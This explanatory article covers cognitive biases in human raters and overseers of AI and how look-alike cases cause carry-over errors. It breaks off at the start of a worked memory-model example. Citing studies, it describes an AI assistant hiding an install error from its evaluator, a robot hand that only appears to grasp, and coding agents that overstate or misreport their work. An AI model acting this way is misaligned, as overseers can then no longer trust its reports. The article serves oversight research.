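# Cognitive Biases in Human Oversight of AI: When Similar-Looking Situations Get the Same Judgement

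## Where human judgement enters AI training, and what a heuristic is

AI developers rely on people to tell good behaviour from bad. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. People also watch systems at work and decide which actions may go ahead. Someone who makes hundreds of these judgements is often reminded of earlier cases and reuses an earlier verdict instead of working out each new one from scratch.

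Suppose a developer pays a rater to score short programs that an AI model has written. The rater gets a script that deletes log files more than thirty days old, reads it line by line, runs it on a test folder, finds it correct and approves it. An hour later the rater gets another script for the same kind of task, with the same layout, tidy comments and sentence of explanation. The rater recognises the pattern, skims the script and approves it. But the new script contains `-mtime -30` where the earlier one had `-mtime +30`, so it deletes the recent files and keeps the old ones.

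The eleven o'clock script is a *look-alike case* because it resembles an earlier case on the surface but calls for a different verdict. Giving it the verdict that was right for the earlier case is a *carry-over error*. The detail that distinguishes the two scripts, here the minus sign, is the *discriminating feature*. The rater's habit makes sense, since most scripts that look like a good script are good. But it raises the question of when people give the same judgement to situations that differ, and what this means for a system trained or supervised on those judgements.

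### Training and supervision

An *evaluator* is anyone whose judgement helps to train or supervise an AI system. A *rater* is an evaluator who scores or compares outputs to produce training data. An *overseer* monitors a running system and can approve or stop its actions.

The same lapse has different consequences in the two jobs. If an overseer lets the faulty script run, it deletes a folder of recent logs that afternoon, and somebody will probably notice. A rater's approval of the script has no immediate effect, but it goes into a dataset with thousands of others and slightly affects what the next model learns to do.

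In practice, AI systems still rely heavily on human overseers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through long tasks, cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, which found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation and 68% run at most ten steps before intervention. The study also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. These rates don't measure how often reviewers check a case carefully rather than repeat an earlier judgement.

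### From comparisons to a trained model

*Human feedback* means ratings, comparisons or corrections by people that a developer uses to train an AI system. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the process for language models. The researchers began with a model already trained on example answers written by people, then went through four stages.

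1. **Outputs.** The model writes several answers to the same prompt, in OpenAI's case between four and nine.
2. **Comparisons.** A rater ranks the answers from best to worst. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its rating and writing work. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each answer figures in eight of them, so one misjudged answer can spoil up to eight comparisons at once.
3. **Reward model.** The developer trains a second model on the comparisons. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and training adjusts it until the answers people preferred get the higher numbers. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts.
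4. **Optimisation.** The original model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model towards higher scores. For this stage OpenAI used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all.

In the last stage, the reward model's predictions replace the raters' verdicts. The method is designed this way to save human time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF its standard form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per choice on average. Each experiment needed between thirty minutes and five hours of this work. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the system did, so each quick choice affected how a large amount of unseen behaviour was scored.

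Developers still train models on preferences. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". Many teams now let another AI model make some or all of the comparisons. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Lambert adds that collecting human data well is among the most opaque parts of the process.

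### The preference formula

A reward model has to turn choices into numbers, and for that its designers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is this:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, meaning how good each one really is by the rater's own standards. Only the difference between them counts, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability: zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers come close to 1 and large negative numbers close to 0. The remaining symbol, β, is the *rationality parameter*. It expresses how reliably people choose the better option. (OpenAI's 2022 paper also contains a β, but there the letter stands for a penalty that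 keeps the model close to its starting point.)

Suppose a correct script A has a reward of 2, a faulty script B has a reward of 1, and β is 1. The difference in reward is 1, and logistic(1) is about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick the correct script. The figure rises to 95 when β is 3, and falls to 55 when β is 0.2 and to 50, which is chance, when β is 0. In training, the developer works backwards from the raters' choices, looking for rewards that make those choices likely.

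Christiano and colleagues took the formula from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 and compared it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. They also allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 73% in the example above to about 71% and limits any answer's expected share of the votes to 95%.

Both devices treat error as noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers typically fix β at one value for all raters and comparisons, which assumes that mistakes are random and equally likely everywhere. Under that assumption, collecting more data corrects the mistakes, because for any β above zero each rater is more likely to choose the better answer than the worse one, and with enough votes the majority is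 right.

Now suppose the correct script A has an unusual layout, while the faulty script B looks just like the one every rater approved an hour ago. Perhaps 70 raters in 100 pick B. No positive β makes the true rewards fit this split, because lowering β moves the expected split towards 50–50 but never past it. The reward model can match the data only by scoring the faulty script higher. This is a *systematic error*, which goes in the same direction each time, so collecting more judgements does not average it out.

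Agreement between raters does not rule it out either. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every labeller had the same chance of picking the better answer and they all erred independently, each would be correct about 84% of the time. But labellers also agree when they make the same error, so shared errors do not lower the agreement rate.

### Heuristics and the biases they produce

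A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) established the term in this field with *Judgment under Uncertainty*, which compares judgements of probability to judgements of distance. People judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object. This generally works because more distant objects look more blurred, but it leads people to overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on clear days. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic error of this kind, in which a generally sound shortcut goes wrong in a predictable direction under particular conditions.

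The *availability heuristic* is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people listened to a list of well-known names and then said whether it held more men or more women. They wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. Fame makes a name easier to recall, and recent examples are also easier to recall. Tversky and Kahneman remark that the risk of a traffic accident seems to go up for a while after one sees a car overturned by the road. At eleven o'clock, the rater's most recent example of a log-deleting script is one that worked.

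The *representativeness heuristic* is judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical example. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate it with Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail. People think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer because he resembles a typical librarian, although there are far more farmers. An experiment showed that people can ignore such proportions almost entirely when they judge by resemblance. Participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each one described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told that the proportions were the reverse. The odds of "engineer" should have been 5.44 times higher in the first condition, but the estimates were essentially the same in both.

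Either heuristic could produce the carry-over error in the script case, and the verdict alone does not show which one did. Availability requires the ten o'clock script, or something like it, to be fresh in memory, while representativeness requires only a general picture of what good scripts look like, so it could mislead a rater who had just started work. Rating also differs from the tasks in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, which studied estimates of frequency and probability rather than verdicts on quality. A verdict includes an estimate of how likely the script is to work, but whether memory affects the verdict in the same way is a question for experiments on judgement from past cases.

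They also found that several of the errors persisted when experimenters encouraged people to be accurate and paid them for correct answers. Researchers with extensive training in statistics avoided the elementary errors but made similar ones when they judged by intuition. So hiring better qualified raters and paying them more may not be enough. People also rarely discover their own biases, because they don't keep track of how often their confident judgements prove right, and a rater who approved the eleven o'clock script will probably never hear about it again.

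### Other reasons for the same wrong verdict

Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, put the number of biases that psychologists have named at more than 180. Two of these biases, as well as simple ignorance, are easy to confuse with carry-over error.

| Error | What goes wrong | In the script case |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over error | The evaluator gives a look-alike case the earlier verdict | The rater skims past the sign because the script looks like one already checked |
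| Automation bias | The evaluator accepts a machine's answer over other evidence, including their own judgement | The rater notices the minus sign, but an automatic checker reports no faults, and the rater approves |
| Confirmation bias | The evaluator looks for evidence that supports a view already held | The rater expects the model to be right, tests only whether the script runs, and sees that it does |
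| Lack of knowledge | The evaluator cannot tell right from wrong even with full attention | The rater looks straight at the minus sign and does not know what it does |

These mix in real work. Vakali and Tantalaki trace both automation bias and confirmation bias to a third heuristic from Tversky and Kahneman, anchoring, in which people start from a given answer and adjust it too little. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied evaluators who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". A rater who has approved good scripts all morning is in a similar position. Workload also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI-suggested labels, hypothesised that people make fewer corrections when each correction takes more work. A rater who must write a paragraph to justify every rejection has a reason to approve that is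 unrelated to memory.

The causes need different remedies. Pointing at the minus sign should be enough for the rater who skimmed, but neither that nor more time will help the rater who can't read it. In a 2022 experiment, people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors although they had unlimited time. Sometimes the distinguishing feature isn't on the screen at all. In another case, researchers used human feedback on flat images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The system learned to move the hand between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as moving towards it. More attention or expertise would not have helped the raters see the difference, but a second camera might have.

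### What developers and researchers have acknowledged

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) cover both of those cases in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their survey is now dated, as the state-of-the-art models it lists are GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, but its classification is still useful. Casper and colleagues called a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if solving it would require something other than RLHF. They classed people's inability to judge very difficult tasks as fundamental, along with a model's ability to mislead its evaluators. They classed cognitive biases as tractable, under simple mistakes "due to limited time, attention, or care", and noted that annotators can share such mistakes.

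The classification may well be right, but the heading fits less well because Tversky and Kahneman found biases even in people who were trying hard and had money at stake. If carry-over error is tractable, fixing it probably requires changing the design of the task or the training, since asking raters to take more care will not be enough.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind acknowledge that human biases affect ratings. Their main example is that reward models tend to score longer answers higher, for which they offer several possible explanations. Raters may be rewarding informative answers, which happen to be longer, or they may simply like length. They may also fall back on the rule that "longer is better" when they are tired or the content is hard to assess, which strengthens the link between length and approval that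 the model later exploits.

Shah and colleagues go on to list other documented biases that could affect raters:

- primacy and recency effects, in which the first or latest items count for too much
- egocentric bias, which may lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs
- self-enhancement bias
- acquiescence, the tendency to agree
- risk-aversion
- myopia

The list doesn't name availability or representativeness, though it includes recency, which is similar to availability. Shah and colleagues warn that the list isn't exhaustive, and they expect new biases to become relevant as AI improves and rating gets harder. They say the biases "likely" affect raters, a claim that is mostly inferred from general psychology.

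*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers some more direct evidence. It examined two sets of human feedback and found that the raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency can have many causes, so these figures do not show how many verdicts raters carried over from an earlier case.

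## List the situations an evaluator could confuse

A person can recognise a carry-over error only if they already know the right verdict. Anyone who wants to measure or prevent these errors therefore needs a list of pairs of situations that require different verdicts but might get the same one, such as the two log-deleting scripts.

The list should also give a reason why an evaluator might confuse each pair. There are three main ones:

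- The evidence is identical. Nothing the evaluator sees differs between the two situations, so the remedy is to show more.
- The evaluator lacks knowledge. The difference is on the screen, but the evaluator doesn't understand what it means. The remedy is training or a different evaluator.
- The evaluator judges by a remembered case. The evaluator could understand the difference but passes over it because the situation resembles an earlier one. The remedy is to change the task so that people notice the difference.

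### When the evidence is identical

In an early example, a simulated robot hand stopped between a ball and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to estimate depth. OpenAI describes this fix in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues.

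Text output, like a camera view, can leave out information the evaluator needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary AI assistant that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. In two possible runs, the driver installs correctly but CUDA fails. The error message appears on the screen in the first run. In the second, the assistant has added `2> /dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages, so the evaluator sees only the line about the driver. In the paper's illustration, the evaluator scores the run with the visible error at −4 and the run with the hidden error at +1.

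When the screen shows no error message, the assistant may never have tried to install CUDA, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the result. This pair is less obvious than the one with the robot hand. An evaluator who assumes nothing was hidden will reward concealment whenever the assistant did hide a failure, and a system trained on such judgements can learn to conceal.

### True features and believed features

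*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) offers a precise way to write down these mistakes using a *belief model*, which describes what an evaluator thinks happened, given what they were shown. The account uses four terms.

1. **Features.** These are the properties of a run that the evaluator cares about, where a run is everything the AI did from start to finish. Each feature has a value, positive if the evaluator likes it and negative if not.
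2. **True features, λ (lambda).** For each run, λ lists how strongly each feature is really present.
3. **Believed features, ε (epsilon).** The evaluator sees an observation, such as a video clip or a report. For each observation, ε lists how strongly the evaluator believes each feature to be present.
4. **Observation return.** This is the evaluator's feedback, a score that the belief model helps to interpret. It is the sum of the believed features, each multiplied by its value.

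The true value of a run is the same sum with λ in place of ε. Both sums use the same feature values, so this evaluator wants the right things and is mistaken only about what happened.

Suppose there are two features, "task done" with a value of +1 and "only looks done" with a value of −1. In one run the robot hand grasps the ball, and in the other the hand stops in front of the ball. Both runs produce the same picture, and the evaluator is fairly confident that it shows a grasp.

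| Run | True features λ | Believed features ε | True value | Observation return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | +1 | 0.8 |
| The hand stops in front of the ball | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | −1 | 0.8 |

Both runs score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Lang and colleagues call the amount by which a score exceeds the true value the overestimation error. It is 1.8 for the run where the hand is only in front of the ball, but the evaluator underestimates the real grasp by just 0.2. So an evaluator who usually assumes success will score good runs almost correctly but greatly overrate bad runs that look the same.

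The earlier paper by Lang and colleagues also contains an observation return, but there the evaluator assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events and averages their values. Lang and Forré consider this an unrealistic account of how people think, so they switched to features. Features are also more practical for a list of pairs, because one feature is often enough to describe the difference between two situations.

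In this model ε depends only on the observation, so if two runs produce the same observation, even a careful expert must believe the same thing about both. But an evaluator can recognize that the observation is insufficient. One who knows that the camera can't show depth might settle on (0.5, 0.5), which gives both runs a score of 0, and ask for another angle.

If two situations produce different observations and the evaluator still believes the same thing about both, more evidence may not help. Lang and Forré point out that ε can differ from λ even when the evaluator sees the entire run. In one example, a reviewer checks code for four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. One piece of code is valid but has a security hole, so its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1). The reviewer sees all of the code but misses the hole, and so believes the features are (0, 0, 0, 1).

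Heuristics can cause this mistake, but the formula does not distinguish them from ignorance. A reviewer who never learned to recognise the hole has the same ε as one who skimmed past it because the code looked like the last ten pieces. Someone who knows ε can sometimes work back from the feedback to the true values, whatever caused the mistake, but the way to prevent the mistake depends on its cause.

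Another limitation of the model is that the human's belief depends only on the current observation. Lang and colleagues state that they assume a "stateless" human, and Lang and Forré's version has the same restriction. Suppose a rater would reject the faulty log-deleting script first thing in the morning but approves it after seeing a good one. The rater then has two different beliefs about the same script, which fits the model only if the earlier script counts as part of the observation. A list of pairs should therefore note what the evaluator is likely to have seen beforehand.

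### Missing knowledge or a remembered case

When an evaluator confuses two situations even though the difference is on the screen, a simple way to investigate why is to warn people that something is wrong and see whether they can find it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained a security flaw, and the visible code was enough to find it.

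Eighty participants received a textbook flaw, an SQL injection, in which text entered by a user becomes part of a database command. Of these, 52 found it. The other 66 received a less familiar-looking flaw with the same root cause. The program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative number. Only 14 found this flaw.

Braz and colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

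| Flaw | Missed it at first | Found it after the warning | Still missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 52 | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The 20 who succeeded on the second attempt evidently had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it on the first. One explained that at first they were "looking mainly for good programming practices". The other 60 are harder to classify. Many may have lacked the knowledge, but when Braz and colleagues asked why people had missed the unchecked number, ten answers mentioned a lack of attention and only six a lack of knowledge or experience. In eight answers, participants said they had mistaken another bug for the vulnerability.

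Nobody in the experiment looked again without a warning, so a second look alone might have been enough for some of the 20. The experiment also doesn't show why people failed to use their knowledge. They may have remembered similar code that was fine, or they may have been checking for something else. A successful warning rules out missing knowledge, but only a further test could show that a remembered case was responsible.

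An evaluator's own account can sometimes show why they might miss a fault. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. This is a clear case of missing knowledge, because someone who doesn't know what faulty Go looks like can read every line and still miss the fault.

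Watching people work is less conclusive. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed 14 developers who thought aloud while programming with AI help, and classified 48.8% of their actions as biased. The study shows how much programming has shifted from writing code to judging it. But the researchers had to infer each bias from what a developer did and said, which is hard to do when an evaluator skims in silence.

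### A procedure for finding pairs

The following steps turn a case that deserves approval into one or more look-alikes:

1. Write down every fact that has to be true for the case to deserve approval, including facts that don't appear on the screen.
2. Change one of these facts so that the right verdict changes, and keep everything else the same. If several facts change at once, it will be unclear which one the evaluator missed.
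3. Work out what the evaluator would see in each situation. It's best to create both and compare the screens, because people who know the answer tend to imagine that it shows.
4. If the screens are the same, record "identical evidence". If they differ, warn a few evaluators that something is wrong. Record "missing knowledge" if they can't explain the difference even when someone points to it, and "remembered case" as a provisional answer if they can.
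5. Record the discriminating feature and where to find it.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and that the service is "deployed and healthy". The work deserves approval only if the fix works, the new version contains it, the service is running that version, and the service responds normally. Now suppose the service is still running the old version but everything else is the same, including the service's normal responses and the agent's report.

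*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session with this situation, in which the health check succeeded but its result named an older version of the code. An evaluator who sees only the agent's sentence has the same evidence in both situations. An evaluator who also sees the health check can read the version identifier, but may skip it because a healthy service normally means a successful deployment. The cause of the confusion can therefore depend on what the evaluator's screen shows, so the list should specify which screen it assumes.

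Asking the agent for confirmation doesn't necessarily add evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent said all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed. An agent could have given the same answer whether or not the column existed.

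The hardest step is usually thinking of the facts to change, and the evaluators' own shortcuts are a good place to start. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four among their developers:

- They treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They relied on a quick look to reveal problems.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

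Each shortcut uses a sign of a fact in place of the fact itself, which suggests a pair of situations that both show the sign when the fact is true in only one. For example, two agents might both have a plan, but only one follows it while the other departs from it halfway through. One interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but the agents could also agree because they made the same mistake.

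Past failures are the other source of situations to list. Yang and colleagues examined 339 false or unsupported claims from sessions in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The other categories were misreported observations, results credited to the wrong thing and faulty technical explanations, and some claims fell into more than one category. Users probably challenge some kinds of error more often than others, so these proportions are a better guide to what to list than to how common each problem is.

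Some evidence suggests that such a catalogue helps. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra check AI agents' reports for unfaithful claims. When asked only whether there were any, it caught 60%. A detector that used the same model, guided by the catalogue of past patterns, caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, and a checklist that helps a model may help people less.

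### A list for a coding agent

Coding agents are a good example because their faulty work often looks good. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, uses the term "surface plausibility" for the polished, idiomatic style of AI-written code, which makes the code harder to review. Clean code may once have been a sign of a careful author, but an agent can produce the same style whether or not the code works.

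Agents' reports can be just as misleading. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from public projects and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file entirely. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs, more than the 366 in which they read something from every file. Those that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

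*AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support. In all nine, the agent claimed that the work was complete. In at least four, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion. Claims of success are therefore the natural place to look for pairs of situations that an evaluator could confuse.

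In the table below, the evaluator is an experienced developer who sees the agent's final report, the changed code and any output the agent quotes.

| Deserves approval | Deserves rejection | What the evaluator sees | Likely cause | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read every file | The agent skipped some files | A report of a complete review | Identical evidence | A log of the files it opened |
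| The tests ran on the final code | The agent changed the code after the tests | The final code and a passing result | Identical evidence | The times of the last edit and the last test |
| An automatic code check found no errors | The check found errors, and the agent filtered them out | A line stating that the check covered 236 files | Identical evidence | The full output |
| The code uses an unfamiliar library correctly | The code misuses the library | All of the code | Missing knowledge | The library's rules, or a reviewer who knows them |
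| The program rejects negative numbers | The program accepts them | All of the code | Missing knowledge or a remembered case | The presence of a range check |
| The service is running the new version | The service is running the old version | A healthy status and a version identifier | Remembered case | Whether the identifier matches the new version |
| The start-up test used the real service | The start-up test used an imitation | A passing test and its code | Remembered case | The service named in the test code |

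The rows about the filtered check, the old version and the imitation service come from Yang and colleagues. In the filtered check, the agent kept only the lines containing the word "Checked" and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Someone who knows the tool couldn't tell from the "Checked" line whether the code was clean, but they would know that the line only records that the check had finished, and could ask for the rest of the output.

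The imitation service is a mock, which programmers use to run a test without the real service. The agent's test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the program would start normally. The program hung the next time the user tried it. If a developer who knows what a mock leaves out trusts such a result, the likely cause is that passing tests look alike. The table entry would have to change for someone who has never come across a mock, because the cause would then be missing knowledge.

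This list can grow very long, so it needs an order. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. By that standard, the service running the old version belongs near the top, because somebody may rely on a fix that isn't there. Another of their agents reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10, and that kind of pair can go lower on the list.

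## How an earlier case comes to answer for a new one

In the last rows of the coding-agent list, the evaluator could have read the version identifier or the name of the service in the test, but the situation looked familiar and the evaluator gave the same verdict as before. Psychologists have studied judgement by resemblance since the early 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate probabilities. The early experiments identified kinds of fact that people leave out when they judge this way, and later models of memory offer a more exact account of why.

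### Facts that change the answer but not the resemblance

The experiment with the lawyers and engineers comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 participants that the group of 100 men included 30 engineers, and told the other 86 that it included 70. Everyone read the same five descriptions and could earn a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel.

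The share of engineers in the group is the *base rate*, meaning how common something is before anyone looks at the individual case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the base rate with the description:

odds of "engineer" = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often such a description would fit an engineer than a lawyer. It is the same for both groups of participants, so it cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's, which leaves (70/30) ÷ (30/70), the 5.44 mentioned earlier. If participants told there were few engineers should have given a description a 50% chance of being an engineer's, those told there were many should have given it about 84%.

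The average answers were 50% and 55%. The difference is small but statistically significant, so Tversky and Kahneman overstated the result a little when they wrote in 1974 that the judgements were essentially the same.

People used the base rate correctly when they had no description, and the two groups answered 30% and 70%. Kahneman and Tversky also gave them a description of Dick, a married man of thirty with no children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. They wrote it to contain no hint of his profession, so the right answers were still 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups. Even an uninformative description led people to ignore the base rate.

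Another experiment in the same paper suggests that they judged by resemblance instead. It used a description of Tom W., an intelligent but uncreative student who likes order, writes dull prose and makes corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The likelihood ranking correlated 0.97 with resemblance and −0.65 with the field's estimated size. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, which the third group estimated to have about three times as many students.

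The psychology students relied on the description even though they didn't trust it. They had heard that it came from a type of personality test, and their median guess was that predictions from such tests would be right 23% of the time. Raters who know that tidy comments prove little might likewise rely on them.

People can also ignore sample size when they make a judgement. In *Subjective Probability* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972), 97 Stanford undergraduates read about a town with two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger one and about 15 in the smaller. The students had to say which hospital has more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the smaller, because chance pushes small samples further from 50%. It would have about 55 such days, and the larger hospital about 25.

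| Answer | Which has more days *above* 60%? | Which has more days *below* 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| The larger hospital | 12 | 9 (correct) |
| The smaller hospital | 10 (correct) | 11 |
| About the same | 28 | 25 |

Only 19 of the 95 answers were correct, fewer than random guessing among the three options would produce. Kahneman and Tversky also asked other groups to estimate how the number of boys would vary from day to day in a region with 10, 100 or 1,000 births. People gave the same spread of percentages for all three. They argue that 60% boys looks equally close to an even split in a large hospital and a small one, so people who judge by resemblance ignore the number of births.

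The minus sign in the log-deleting script is a similar kind of fact, because it barely changes how the script looks. But resemblance led people away from the base rate in the experiment with lawyers and engineers, whereas it agrees with the base rate here, because most scripts that look like a good one are good. So the rater isn't neglecting the base rate, and telling the rater how many scripts are faulty wouldn't show which ones.

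### Underweighted more often than ignored

Many textbooks concluded from these experiments that people ignore base rates. Koehler's *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (2010), a literature review first printed in 1996, rejects this. It found that people almost always use base rates to some extent, including in the experiments with lawyers and engineers. How much they use them depends on the task, and they give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience.

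Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, also treated the use of base rates as a matter of degree. They returned to the lawyers and engineers problem and argued that the base rate matters only if the descriptions are a random sample of the hundred. A participant who doesn't picture the problem that way has no reason to revise a probability.

Evaluators usually learn base rates from hundreds of cases rather than being told them, and people seem to use base rates most when they learn them this way. An experienced rater probably has a fair idea of how often scripts of a certain kind are faulty. But if they are hardly ever faulty, knowing this gives the rater another reason to skim.

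There is also some doubt that resemblance explains all of the early results. In one problem from their 1972 paper, Kahneman and Tversky told people that 72 families in a city had children in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl, and asked how many had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two orders are about equally likely, but 75 of 92 people thought the second was rarer, and the median estimate was 30 families. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was because five boys and a girl look less typical of the population than three of each.

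Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2018), in *Is It a Judgment of Representativeness?*, reversed the direction of the comparison. In three experiments, most participants judged the *more* typical order to be less likely, which resemblance alone can't explain. The direction of the comparison clearly also affects the judgement. An answer that fits the representativeness heuristic may therefore have another cause, so it helps to have a theory that states exactly how resemblance leads to a judgement.

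### Adding up the stored cases

Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, complain that "vague heuristics such as availability and representativeness" do little to explain how memory produces judgements. Dougherty had already helped to build an alternative, *MINERVA-DM* (Dougherty, Gettys and Ogden, 1999), which extends MINERVA 2, an existing mathematical model of memory, to judgements of likelihood.

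1. **Store.** Every experience leaves its own trace in memory, a list of features with the values +1, −1 or 0. Some features never make it into the trace, and these get a 0.
2. **Compare.** A new case, also a list of features, acts as a probe. The model compares it with every trace. For each feature, it multiplies the value in the probe by the value in the trace, then adds up the results and divides by the number of features that are not 0 in both.
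3. **Cube.** The activation of a trace is its similarity to the third power.
4. **Sum.** The model adds up the activations. The larger the total, the more likely the event seems.

The similarity of trace i to the probe is Sᵢ = Σ PⱼTᵢⱼ / Nᵢ, and its activation is Aᵢ = Sᵢ³. Pⱼ is feature j of the probe, Tᵢⱼ is the same feature of the trace, and Nᵢ is the number of features that count.

Suppose each case has ten features. A trace that matches the new case on nine and differs on one has a similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, while a trace that matches on seven and differs on three has a similarity of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Cubing these gives activations of 0.512 and 0.064. The first trace is twice as similar but counts eight times as much, so a few close matches can outweigh many loose ones.

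Sprenger and colleagues used a later model called HyGene, which works the same way but adds a limit on attention. In this model, a person compares a possibility only with the alternatives they have in mind, and its judged probability is its share of the total strength. That probability rises when the person has fewer alternatives in mind. In two experiments, the probabilities people gave to the separate possibilities added up to too much, and, as expected, the excess was larger when their attention was divided while they judged. An overseer who is busy with something else may likewise think of fewer things that could be wrong with a healthy-looking deployment.

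HyGene failed a third test. Contrary to its prediction, people whose attention was divided while they were first learning the material gave higher judgements later. These people could also recall fewer alternatives. The link between memory and judgement therefore held in all three experiments, but the model's equations need revising.

### A worked example

A simplified calculation shows how this sort of memory can produce a carry-over error. Similarity here is the share of features two cases have in common. As in MINERVA-DM, a memory's activation is its similarity to the new case, cubed. The *recalled harm share* is the total activation of the harmful memories divided by the total activation of all memories.

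An overseer approves commands for a coding agent and remembers 22 earlier ones, of which 20 were safe and two did harm. Each command has ten features, such as its length, its format and the tool it uses. One of these features, whether the command acts on the live database or a test copy, determines whether it is harmful. The overseer stops a command if at least 10% of the earlier commands they recall did harm.

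Two new commands arrive that differ only in this feature.

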